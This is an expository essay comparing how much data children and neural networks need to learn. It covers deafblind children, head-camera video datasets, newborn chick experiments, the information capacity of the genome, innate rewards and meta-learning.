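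Measured in bits, language is a tiny part of what a child perceives. The 20 million words that an average child hears by age three come to about 100 million bits, at five characters a word and one bit a character. Her eyes send her brain more than five million times as much over the same period. Yet the kind of data evidently matters much more than the amount, since a lack of accessible language can do lasting harm, while blind children can learn language without the visual data.

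Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading become fully intelligent on far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. He gives no count to support this, and signed conversation counts as language just as speech does.

### Deafblind children

Helen Keller, the best-known person who could neither see nor hear, is a misleading test of whether people can learn without those senses, because she had both until she lost them to an illness at 19 months. By then she had begun to speak and, at the average rate in Frank's transcripts, would have heard about 10 million words.

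Costain and Rose (2026), in *Bodily-sensory modalities are linguistic modalities*, distinguish people who become deafblind after learning a language from those who are deafblind from birth or their first year. In the second group, complete loss of both senses is rare and additional disabilities are the norm. Most never acquire a language because they get too little exposure to one they can perceive, and they depend on round-the-clock care. These outcomes are very different from the normal intelligence in Patel's argument, but they don't prove that the amount of sensory data matters. Lack of language could explain much of the difference, as could the epilepsy and brain malformations that *Cognitive Assessment of Children Who Are Deafblind* mentions among the conditions that often accompany deafblindness.

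Costain and Rose also report that the few existing surveys found no link between how severe a child's sensory loss was and how far the child's thinking or communication was delayed. We would expect this if the amount of sensory input mattered little. But there is no standard test for these children, so researchers could easily have missed a link.

*Cognitive potential of children and adolescents with CHARGE syndrome and deafblindness* (Skei, Skei and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea more directly. CHARGE is a rare genetic condition that often damages both sight and hearing. Fifteen young people with the condition, about half of them deafblind, took a standard intelligence test on which the average score is 100. Under the usual rules, the deafblind group did significantly worse than the others. The researchers then continued the test with larger print, signed and tactile instructions, and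 extra time, and both groups scored about 84.

This result suggests that ordinary tests underestimate deafblind children. It is weaker evidence of how much sensory data a mind needs, because most of the children had some remaining sight or hearing and all of them used speech or signs. The exact scores are also uncertain, because the paper gives an average of 87.5 for all fifteen children, which is impossible if both groups averaged 84.

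Early access to sound may also help. *Cochlear implantation in deafblind patients*, a review of research on implants that stimulate the hearing nerve, includes seven children with Usher syndrome type 1, who are born deaf and gradually lose their sight. Those who received implants before age two tended to have better cognitive outcomes, but seven children are too few to show that earlier implantation was the cause.

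### Choosing what to look at

Deafblind children explore less as well as sensing less. Costain and Rose cite a review of 13 studies in which these children rarely explored objects by themselves. A sighted child chooses much of her own data. Human vision is sharp only within a few degrees of the centre of gaze, so even turning her eyes changes the detail she sees. Engineers select and filter a model's pretraining text, but the text doesn't change in response to what the model has not yet learned. In later training, though, engineers use reinforcement learning, where the model's own actions determine some of its data.

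Choosing examples can, in principle, greatly reduce how many a learner needs. In the puzzle of the 2²⁰ rules, twenty informative examples were enough, but a learner who could only test the rules one at a time would need about half a million tries on average.

Experiments show real but smaller benefits. In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark except for daily sessions on a small carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the walking kittens learned to put out their paws when approaching a surface and to avoid a steep drop, although the passengers caught up after a couple of days of moving freely in the light. The experiment tested the link between sight and movement, so its results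 may not apply to learning words or concepts.

In *Is It Better to Select or to Receive?* (2014), Douglas Markant and Todd Gureckis asked people to work out how to sort shapes into two categories. Some participants chose which examples to see, and others saw exactly the examples that someone else had chosen. The advantage of choosing depended on the kind of rule. When the rule was simple, the choosers learned better, because each choice tested an idea they had at that moment. A network that learns from video recorded by a child's head camera likewise receives examples that suited the child's questions.

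## What do networks learn when given a child's own view of the world?

Researchers can record what a child sees and hears, train a network on the recording, and test what the network has learned. This avoids converting a childhood into bits or tokens, and because the child and the network get the same data, the main difference is the learner.

### Cameras on children's heads

The first large collection, *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021), contains about 500 hours of video from three children, known as S, A and Y. They wore a head-mounted camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The picture is often blurred, and the narrow view tends to cut off the child's hands and anything they hold.

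*The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) describes a second collection, BabyView, filmed with a sharper camera mounted on a child's safety helmet. The camera's tall field of view takes in both an adult's face and the toy in the child's hand. Thirty-one families recorded 868 hours, mostly at home, with children from about six months to three years old. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes BabyView as the largest collection of its kind. Neither collection represents children in general, because the SAYCam parents were academics and 24 of the 31 BabyView families had at least one parent with a graduate degree.

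The BabyView recordings total about 7% of one child's waking hours up to age three, and they leave out touch and the child's own decisions about where to look. A network that learns little from them may have failed because of this missing experience. Success is more informative, because a network that learns a skill well has done so with less experience than a child gets.

### Words and objects from one child's video

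In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of S's recordings, about five days of waking life. One part of the network turned a video frame into a list of numbers, and another part did the same for spoken words. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and words came from the same moment, and less alike otherwise. The recordings had no labels linking words to things, so the network could learn "ball" only because balls were in view more often when someone said the word.

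The researchers tested it with a task from infant research, in which the learner hears a word and picks one of four pictures, so guessing scores 25%. The network was right about 62% of the time on 22 categories taken from S's own videos, but only about 35% of the time on 64 categories of objects photographed against a white background. Much of what it had learned was therefore tied to how things looked in S's home. The child in the zoo example, who recognises a zebra in a picture book, is far better at recognising things that look different from the examples she has seen, though she has had three years of experience instead of five days.

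Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the work with all three SAYCam children. Automatic transcription gave them 266,000 utterances, about seven times as many as before. Networks trained on each child's recordings separately all learned to match words with pictures, and could also do so in the other children's videos. The earlier result therefore extends beyond S, although the tests still covered mainly concrete nouns that were common in the recordings.

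Other experiments use the video without the words. Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, used a general-purpose image network with no built-in information about objects, or even about which parts of a picture are next to each other. It learned to produce similar outputs for differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same frame. They trained it on 137 to 194 hours of video from one child at a time, then tested how well it could recognise and outline things in nine tests.

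On average, these networks reached 65% to 70% of the score of an identical network trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. An untrained network reached 19%, and one trained on a tenth of ImageNet reached 70%. The networks trained on children's video gave more weight to backgrounds. A related model, given half-hidden pictures to complete, usually got the colour and rough outline right but drew implausible legs on a dog.

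The child's viewpoint did not seem to make the data especially useful. Networks trained on two hundred hours of head-camera video from adults scored 66%, and those trained on the same amount of short YouTube clips scored 75%. Orhan and Lake estimate that a realistic childhood would supply about a hundred times more video than they had, but they don't know how much that would raise the scores. For each test, their networks also needed a small additional layer trained on labelled examples, which is help that children don't get.

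### Counting the images a child sees

In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tried to express a child's visual experience as a number of images. They also showed pictures for 0.3 seconds each to 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults, who chose among 16 categories such as bear, clock and bicycle. Some pictures had specks of noise or smeared outlines. On these, even the 4- to 6-year-olds beat networks trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on far larger collections, of up to 3.6 billion images, sometimes did better than adults.

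The eyes come to rest about three times a second. Counting each rest as one image, Huber and colleagues estimated that 13- to 15-year-olds had seen 779 million images. The network closest to them in accuracy on distorted pictures, at about 65%, had processed 7.2 billion images including repeats, or nine times as many. Because most glances show nearly the same scene as the one before, the researchers also tried counting one image every second, every eight seconds and every minute. At one a minute, a 14-year-old has seen about four million images, and the network has processed well over a thousand times as many.

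The gap disappears if a child's experience is instead counted as one image every eight seconds. By that count, a six- or seven-year-old has seen roughly 13 million images. A network called BiT-M was about as robust as a child of that age after learning from 14 million different photographs, although it went through them many times.

Comparing children of different ages provides evidence that doesn't depend on the count. If people cope with distorted pictures because they have seen so many images, older children should cope much better than younger ones. But relative to their own scores on clear pictures, the 4- to 6-year-olds were already nearly as robust as adults. Their lower overall scores came largely from particular categories, such as clocks, where they recognised 36% of undistorted pictures against 97% for adults. Children could still have had the crucial experience before age four,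 the youngest age tested.

These networks learned from web photographs, so their data differed from the children's in kind as well as amount. Huber and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate, extrapolated from more natural video, that the networks of the time would have needed millions of years of such video to recognise objects as well as people do. The estimate assumes that the training method stays the same.

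### Predicting a frame from a few of its pieces

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on BabyView with a different training task. A world model is a learned predictor of what happens next, and "zero-shot" means the network performs a task without any examples of it.

Each exercise uses two video frames taken between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart and divided into 1,024 small squares. The network receives the whole first frame and a random 10% of the second, about 102 squares. It has to fill in the rest, and training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the real pixels:

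Error = average of (real second frame − predicted second frame)²

The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few squares from the second mainly indicate how the objects and the camera moved. In a test on 100 clips, revealing ten squares reduced the prediction error by 65%, and revealing 102 reduced it by 90%.

After training, the researchers query the network by slightly changing its input, without changing its parameters. To find where a point moves, they paint a white dot on it in the first frame and see where the dot appears in the predicted second frame. To judge depth, they do the same with two images taken from side-by-side positions, like the views from two eyes, because the dot shifts less when the point is farther away.

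To find an object's outline, the researchers move one small piece of it and hold the corners of the picture still. If the piece is part of a cup and the network has learned that cups hold together, it predicts that the rest of the cup will move too and the table will stay where it was. To test what the network has learned about physics, the researchers show it where a hand will be in the second frame, and it predicts what happens to the objects the hand touches.

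The full 868 hours equal about three months of waking life at ten hours a day. The table gives results for BabyZWM, the version with a billion parameters. The specialised systems learned their tasks from labelled answers.

| Test | BabyZWM | Same design, 7,000 hours of varied video | Best rival design trained on BabyView | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a point between two frames (accuracy) | 65% | 74% | 35% | 63% |
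| Judging which of two points is farther away (guessing scores 50%) | 89% | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Outlining an object (overlap with the true outline) | 50% | 61% | 48% | 62% |
| Predicting the effect of a moving hand (guessing scores 50%) | 95% | 100% | 37% | None available |

BabyZWM has a large lead over other models trained on the same video in tests of motion, depth and physics. Its lead in outlining objects is negligible, and one of the other models overtook it, scoring 52%, when given sharper images. A smaller BabyZWM with 170 million parameters scored 94% on depth, higher than the large version. People scored 84.5% on the depth test, but they saw only one image of each scene, while the network had two.

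Aw and colleagues then used only 132 hours of recordings, about 13 days of waking life, from a single child aged 9 to 30 months. Performance stayed similar on most tasks. It also held up when the network was trained on the clips once in order of the child's age, with shuffling only within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day. Children experience events in order too, but this is a demanding test for networks, which often forget earlier material when they learn one thing after another.

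The network still trained on the footage more than once. Training used about 100 million pairs of frames, but 132 hours of video contain only about 14 million frames, so each frame started about seven pairs on average, and each pair had different squares hidden. This is a milder form of the repetition that complicates the comparison between BabyLM models and children.

The physics test has 100 pairs of pictures. It is lenient because a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture. On a finer scale, where 1 is a perfect match, BabyZWM scored 0.93 when a hand moved part of a single object but 0.74 when it moved the bottom object in a stack.

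Aw and colleagues did not test object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, which psychologists have reported in five-month-old infants. Their network handles only two frames, so it has no memory to keep track of a hidden toy. The main physics test doesn't cover weight either, though in a preliminary trial of 12 scenes the network predicted that heavy objects would push light ones aside but not the reverse. The network also didn't learn the names of anything.

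No children took these tests. The researchers assumed that people would do almost perfectly on most of them and used specialised software as a substitute for human participants. The results show that a network can learn some basic visual skills from a few weeks or months of a child's view, but they don't show whether an infant would need more or less visual experience to learn the same skills.

### Chicks that have seen one object

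Researchers can control everything a newborn animal sees. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University hatches chicks in darkness and raises each one alone in a chamber with screens for walls. In the experiments behind *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), each chick at first saw only one object, a virtual one that turned through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to such an object and stay close to it. The researchers later showed the object from new angles on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the opposite screen, and measured how much time the chick spent near each.

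Seeing an object from a new angle can change the image more than swapping it for another object does. The unfamiliar object also appeared from the angles the chick had seen its own object from, so a chick that chose the most familiar-looking image could easily pick the wrong object. The chicks still recognised their own object.

*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls this "one-shot" learning and contrasts it with the thousands to millions of labelled images that machines typically need. But a chick that glimpsed its one object once a second for twelve hours a day would collect about 300,000 images of it in a week.

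To give networks the same visual experience as the chicks, the group built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded what an animal moving through it would see. The 2021 controlled-rearing study trained a common type of image network on these images, and *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) trained a more general-purpose type that learned from the order in which the images appeared. Both types learned to recognise the object from new angles, so on this task they needed no more data than the chicks.

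The machines did worse when they had to act. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) tested artificial agents that learned to see and move together in the virtual chamber. The agents came to prefer the object they had grown up with, as chicks do, but they tended to recognise it only from familiar angles, whereas almost all the chicks recognised it from new ones. A network can therefore extract the right information from what an animal sees without learning to use it as the animal does.

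### What has to be built in

Some psychologists, notably Elizabeth Spelke, have argued that infants have innate knowledge of objects, partly because they show such knowledge very early. The networks' results weaken that argument, because the networks began with random parameters and learned to outline objects and predict what a push would do from less visual experience than a toddler has had. This doesn't prove that infants learn the same way. The children wearing the cameras were also at least five months old, so they already knew a good deal about how to look at things and handle them, which affected what the cameras recorded.

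BabyZWM's performance also depended on its training task and on how the researchers extracted answers from it. When they hid 90% of both frames during training instead of only the second, the smaller version's accuracy fell from 62% to 54% on motion and from 94% to 72% on depth. When they kept the original training but replaced their queries with a search for similar-looking patches, it scored 53% on motion and 87% on depth.

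Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have built procedures like their queries into the brain, while experience supplies the knowledge they use. Such procedures would be compact enough to fit in a genome. But an innate procedure is hard to distinguish from innate knowledge. For example, the query that finds outlines treats whatever moves together as one object, which is close to what Spelke says infants know.

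The researchers built this design on years of earlier work, not on the 868 hours of video. In that work, people tried different networks and training exercises, tested them on labelled pictures and kept what worked. Aw and colleagues say that search can discover such structure, and that evolution may have done so. If we count evolution as part of a child's training, we should count this search as part of the network's, though nobody has added up how much data the search used.

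## What could evolution have written into the genome?

Innate procedures like those Aw and colleagues propose could fit in a genome, but the contents of a large trained network could not. The human genome is a string of about three billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, so it carries at most 2 bits:

3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the genome at 3GB. That would be its size at one byte, or 8 bits, per base pair, but a base pair needs only 2 bits, so the genome fits in about 750MB. People carry two copies, one from each parent, but the copies are so similar that the second adds little information.

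Much of the genome also seems to do nothing that matters for survival. Biologists estimate the useful part by comparing species, because DNA changes more slowly over millions of years where a mutation would harm its carrier. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) estimated it at 8.2% in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports a newer estimate, from 240 mammal species, of at least 11.6%. That is 332 million base pairs, or 83 megabytes at 2 bits per pair.

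The true amount of useful information could be lower or higher. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, point out that several different sequences can often do the same job, so a preserved base pair probably carries less than 2 bits. They also note that DNA under selection too weak to detect could hold a good deal of information in total. Whatever the total, it must specify the liver, the skeleton and the immune system as well as the brain.

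The table compares the genome with two language models and with the brain's wiring. The model sizes assume 2 bytes per parameter, and the 5 trillion parameters are Patel's rough estimate for leading models. The brain's figure comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Zador's *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). The figure is based on 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Specifying which of 10¹¹ neurons each synapse targets takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10¹¹).

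| Store of information | Size | Compared with the whole genome |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the genome that selection visibly preserves | 83 megabytes | one ninth |
| Whole human genome | 750 megabytes | 1 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 350 gigabytes | 470 times |
| Leading model (5 trillion parameters) | 10 terabytes | 13,000 times |
| List of the brain's connections | 460 terabytes | 600,000 times |

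The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its genome has ample room to list every connection between them. The human genome is about 30 times as long, but a human brain has hundreds of millions of times as many neurons.

These raw sizes exaggerate the mismatch, because networks store information wastefully. Engineers can often delete 90% of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy. But a tenth of a leading model would still be over a thousand times the size of the genome.

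The 20 million words an average child hears by age three hold about 100 million bits, and 83 megabytes of genome could hold more than six times as much. The genome is far too small to contain a fully trained brain, but it has room for a substantial prior.

### How fast selection adds information

Natural selection may not have filled even the available room. Suppose that only the better-adapted half of a population has offspring. Hledík and colleagues measure the strength of selection in one generation as:

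C = sum over all genotypes of x × w × log₂ w

Here x is the share of the population with a given genotype, and w is the number of offspring that genotype leaves relative to the average. In the example, half the population has a w of 2 and the other half leaves no offspring, so C is ½ × 2 × log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

Early theorists concluded that a genome could gain no more than C bits per generation. Kimura (1961) estimated in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* that the ancestors of higher animals had gained about 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. That is 12.5 megabytes, gained at an average of one bit every five years.

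A second proposed limit comes from mutation, which keeps destroying information that selection has stored, but this limit must be too strict. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* summarises an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that mammals can't maintain more than 25 megabytes, or about 10⁸ meaningful base pairs. About one base pair in 10⁸ mutates in each generation, so a genome with that many meaningful base pairs suffers about one harmful mutation per generation. If selection can remove only about one per generation, any further information decays. However, selection visibly preserves 332 million base pairs, about three times the proposed maximum.

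Hledík and colleagues proved a much looser limit on how fast information can accumulate:

Information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the size of the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which both parents undergo selection. The older limit did not include N. A population can approach the new limit only when selection is weak at each position in the genome, making some variants more likely at many positions instead of fixing one variant at a few. In one simulation, 40 organisms each had 1,000 such positions. Selection stored less than a tenth of a bit at each position, for a total of 88 bits.

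With an effective population of 10,000 and C at only 0.03, the formula allows 600 bits per generation, which over a million generations would add up to a tenth of the human genome's capacity. The older limit would have allowed 30,000 bits, about 4 kilobytes, over the same period. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that our ancestors gained information at 600 bits per generation, because some selection was probably strong, which is inefficient, and some may have undone earlier adaptations.

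Even 600 bits per generation is only 0.06 bits for each of the 10,000 lives. A person's eyes send the brain 12 million bits every second, by the corrected estimate from the optic nerve. Almost none of what an animal learns reaches its descendants through its genes, because selection depends only on how many offspring it leaves. An ancestor who knew where to find water in a drought might have had more surviving children, but they would not have inherited that knowledge genetically.

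Zador describes evolution as drawing on the experiences of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. If we count all of that as training data, a human mind takes far more data to produce than any model. But a newborn receives at most 750 megabytes of it through the genome, however many ancestors it has.

### What a short rule can do

One bit of prior information can save a learner more than one example. In the puzzle of the 2²⁰ rules, a 17-bit prior saved 17 examples when each example halved the list of remaining rules, but 112 when each eliminated only a tenth of it. Innate information therefore saves the most examples when each example rules out few possibilities.

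A short rule can also determine a very large number of connections. If each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, the result is a grid, and the rule is the same length for a billion neurons as for a hundred. Cells of different types carry different molecules on their surfaces, which growing nerve fibres use to find their targets. The genome needs only one copy of a rule for how experience strengthens synapses, even if the rule applies to all 10¹⁴ of them.

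Engineers save data in a similar way with convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition. These networks apply the same small set of parameters at every position in a picture, so they don't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner.

Zador also gives a one-sentence rule: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. AlphaZero played 140 million games to carry out that instruction. A short rule can therefore leave nearly all the learning still to do, so we can't judge from an innate rule's length alone how much data it saves.

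In animals, innate wiring often provides a framework that experience fills in. When young rats first explore outside the nest, certain neurons immediately begin to fire at particular places, forming a map. The rats are born with the tendency to make maps but must learn each one. Monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first see them, though they must still learn to recognise individuals. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, add that before an animal learns any particular task, its visual cortex contains edge detectors and its auditory cortex contains an orderly map of pitch. They suggest that neural networks could need far less data if they started from similar structures instead of random numbers.

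### Squeezing a network through a genome

Zador's group has tested how much skill a small artificial genome can carry. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used a large network to perform a task and a much smaller one as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the entire large network.

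In the first experiment, the researchers trained the large network to recognise handwritten digits. After 10,000 pictures, they adjusted the small network to reproduce the large network's connections as closely as possible. They then rebuilt the large network from the small network's output, trained it on more pictures, and repeated the cycle 500 times. Finally, they tested the rebuilt network before training it again.

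| Task | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Both tasks have ten categories, so guessing would score 10%. In the first row, a genome of 1,973 parameters replaced a network of 636,010. At 4 bytes per parameter, that genome takes up about 8 kilobytes, so 83 megabytes could hold about ten thousand such genomes. On the video game BeamRider, the rebuilt network played almost as well as a fully trained one after about 3,500-fold compression.

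On the photographs, the compressed genome let the network start at 76%, which saved the examples an ordinary network needs to reach that level. From there, the network with the genome improved at the same rate as the ordinary one.

Another test on the digits suggests that innate information can also speed up learning. When the researchers shuffled the rebuilt network's connections, its accuracy fell to chance, but it then learned markedly faster. Shuffling preserves only the overall mix of strong and weak connections, which a genome could specify with a few numbers.

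The head start carried over to some new tasks. The photograph genome cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying the whole trained network worked equally well but meant transferring 92 times as many parameters. However, a network built from the digit genome learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from random numbers.

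When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version did better than the direct copy, reaching 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes instead of 4.8. Compression may have discarded details specific to the photographs and kept features that both tasks use.

Creating the genome took 500 rounds, or about 83 passes through the digit pictures, whereas an ordinary network needed about 20 passes. The procedure also copied learned connections back into the genome, which natural selection can't do, and Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic. The experiments therefore show how much skill a small genome can hold, but not how long evolution would take to produce such a genome.

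The brain would also need far more compression than any of these networks, about 600,000-fold to fit a list of all its connections into the genome. Larger networks may allow more compression, because each neuron's label gets only slightly longer as the number of neurons grows, but nobody has shown that a network close to the size of a brain could keep its skills after compression.

### Skills at birth

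Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Foals walk within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea. None of these animals has had time to learn its skill from large amounts of data, though foals do move their legs in the womb.

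Deer mice provide better evidence because researchers have separated the effects of genes and upbringing. Closely related species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. When mothers of one species raised young of another, the young still dug like their biological parents, so a genome can evidently store quite specific behaviour.

Wood's chicks became attached to a virtual object by imprinting, which combines a simple innate tendency with rapid learning. In nature, chicks usually imprint on their mother, and none of their ancestors had seen a virtual object. Evolution could have supplied the tendency to become attached without any knowledge of the object.

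Human babies can do far less than foals. Zador calls humans an outlier because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. He expects selection to favour innate skills when the same behaviour works in every generation, since animals competent at birth are more likely to survive. Learning is useful when conditions change. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

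Shuvaev and colleagues simulated the first half of this argument. In their model, an animal's chance of surviving each period depended on how well it performed a task, and within several dozen generations, animals born with the skill replaced those that had to learn it. They note that the model can't explain why mammals stay helpless for so long. Foals therefore show what a mammal's genome can hold, but they are poor evidence about how much human ability is innate.

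Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that there is a strong case that evolution contributed a lot to human vision, hearing and movement. Our ancestors needed these abilities for hundreds of millions of years. But evolution could not have prepared the child at the zoo for the sound of the word "zebra".

### Goals instead of knowledge

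Evolution may have reduced the amount of data humans need to learn, mainly by giving them goals. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, argues this in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He thinks the brain's great advantage is its reward functions, not its architecture.

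Innate rewards could work like a curriculum. A baby who enjoys faces, voices and making things happen will seek out experiences that teach her about people and objects, whereas in pretraining a token in a page of advertising counts as much as one in a physics textbook. Each reward might take up very little of the genome.

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimates that over 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch, while less than 10%, including the brainstem, does not. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* compares the learning part to a network that starts with random parameters. Under this proposal, the other part is mostly hardwired and sets the goals and rewards that guide the learning.

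A cortex that learns from scratch in this sense can still have priors. Its layout and learning rules can be innate, just as a network has a design before training begins. Byrnes denies only that the cortex starts with useful content. Zador gives the genome a larger role, suggesting for example that innate circuits in the brain's face and language areas help children learn quickly.

Injuries and disabilities support the idea that the cortex is flexible. In people born blind, other senses take over the area that normally handles vision. Sutskever points out that children who have had half their brain removed still develop all the usual regions, squeezed into the remaining half. Zador himself notes that the visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring.

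The monkeys that had never seen a face still preferred faces, so something innate must have guided them. It could have been a crude detector outside the cortex, as Byrnes's division would require, though his percentages remain a hypothesis.

Any theory of innate goals has to explain how a genome could specify abstract goals. Sutskever finds it easy to see how evolution could make people like certain smells, because smell sensors respond to particular chemicals. But people also care about their standing with others, and no sensor detects that. He considered whether the genome might attach a reward to activity at a fixed place in the cortex, but rejected the idea because cortical regions can move when half the brain is missing.

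Another answer, suggested by Asterisk's account, is that the genome specifies only simple cues, which the hardwired part of the brain uses to train the part that learns. Suppose a baby's brainstem responds with pleasure to a smile or a warm voice. Her cortex learns to predict that response, and years later she feels proud of a school report because good reports have led to smiles. A blind child could learn from the voice. This would explain how a few innate signals could grow into complicated wishes, but the child would need experience to form them.

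Sutskever proposes that emotions serve as a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without finishing the game. A learner without a value function might take thousands of steps before getting any feedback. Sutskever thinks it could still learn the same things, but more slowly, so in his view a good value function improves sample efficiency.

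His evidence for the role of emotions is a case he remembers reading about, in which a man lost his emotions after brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. This suggests that emotions matter for making decisions, but it is weak evidence that they speed up learning, since the man had presumably learned most of what he knew before the injury.

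### Testing goals in machines

An experiment with a simulated running animal shows that a reward alone doesn't determine what a learner will do. Shuvaev and colleagues rewarded the animal only for moving forward quickly. Networks that started with random connections often learned to tumble on their heads or slide on their backs, while networks built from a compressed genome ran normally from the first attempt.

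The researchers then made gravity 50% stronger. The compressed network did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts. A direct copy of an ordinary trained network learned much more slowly, because it first had to unlearn its odd way of moving. Both networks had the same reward, so the difference came from their starting connections.

Game-playing agents with a built-in reward for curiosity offer a more direct test of innate goals. In some Atari games, points are so rare that an agent moving at random almost never scores any, and so has nothing to learn from. In 2020 DeepMind built an agent, Never Give Up, whose reward at each step had two parts:

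Reward = points scored + β × novelty

The number β sets how much curiosity counts. Novelty is high when the current scene differs from those the agent has seen earlier in the same game, and higher still if the agent has rarely seen anything similar in past games. DeepMind compared scenes mainly on features that help identify the action the agent has just taken. Without this, a simple novelty reward would keep an agent staring at television static, which is always new. The agent learned to score in Pitfall!, a game in which earlier agents had typically scored nothing unless they could copy human play.

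Its successor, Agent57, also learned how much weight to give curiosity and how far ahead to plan. It was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari set. These results support part of Marblestone's case, since a reward that takes little code to write made some very hard games learnable. But Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames, about 40 years of play at 60 frames a second, to pass the human score on every game. Curiosity alone did not bring the agent close to human efficiency, though children are born with other drives as well, and the agent had no childhood before its first game.

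## Is evolution a way of learning to learn?

Besides supplying goals and wiring, evolution could have made the brain a faster learner. An ancestor who recognised a new danger after two encounters would probably have left more descendants than one who needed ten. Evolution would then be a form of meta-learning, with natural selection as the slow outer loop and learning within each animal's lifetime as the fast inner loop. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) gives evolution as an example of this.

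### The two loops

One common kind of meta-learning searches for starting parameters from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. In the notation of Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, slightly simplified, the outer loop looks for the θ that minimises:

Average over tasks T of L_T(θ_T), where θ_T = θ − α × (slope of L_T at θ)

Here θ (theta) is the set of starting parameters, T is one of a range of tasks, and L_T is the error on that task. The inner loop starts from θ and uses a few examples of T to calculate the slope, which is how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error, with α (alpha) setting the size of the step. The result, θ_T, is the network after learning. The outer loop tests this network on new examples of the same task, adjusts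 θ, and starts again with other tasks.

| Symbol | In a network | In evolution |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Starting parameters | What the genome specifies about a newborn's brain |
| T | One task | The conditions one animal meets in its life |
| α | Size of each learning step | How strongly experience changes the brain |
| θ_T | Parameters after learning | The adult brain, which dies with the animal |
| L_T | Error after learning | Failure to leave offspring |

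Ordinary training minimises the average of L_T(θ), the error before any further learning, which can lead to a very different starting point. Fernando and colleagues showed this with sine waves. In each "lifetime", a network saw ten points from one wave, took five learning steps, and then had to predict other points on it. The wave's height and position changed between lifetimes, so a network that couldn't learn could do no better than draw the average of all the waves. Simulated evolution produced networks that drew a sine wave at the start of each lifetime and quickly adjusted it to fit the ten points. They adapted faster than a network given ordinary training on the same family of waves.

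### Twenty switches

The best-known demonstration that learning can help evolution is a simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987). Each organism has 20 possible connections in its brain, and only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations benefits it. One gene controls each connection by setting it correctly, setting it wrongly, or leaving it as a switch that the organism sets during its life. The organism learns by trying random settings of its switches and stops if it finds the right combination.

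Without switches, an organism with 19 correct connections is no better off than one with none, so selection can't favour it. Even if a perfect organism appears by chance, mating mixes its genes with a partner's and usually destroys the combination. Hinton and Nowlan's simulated evolution never solved the problem without learning.

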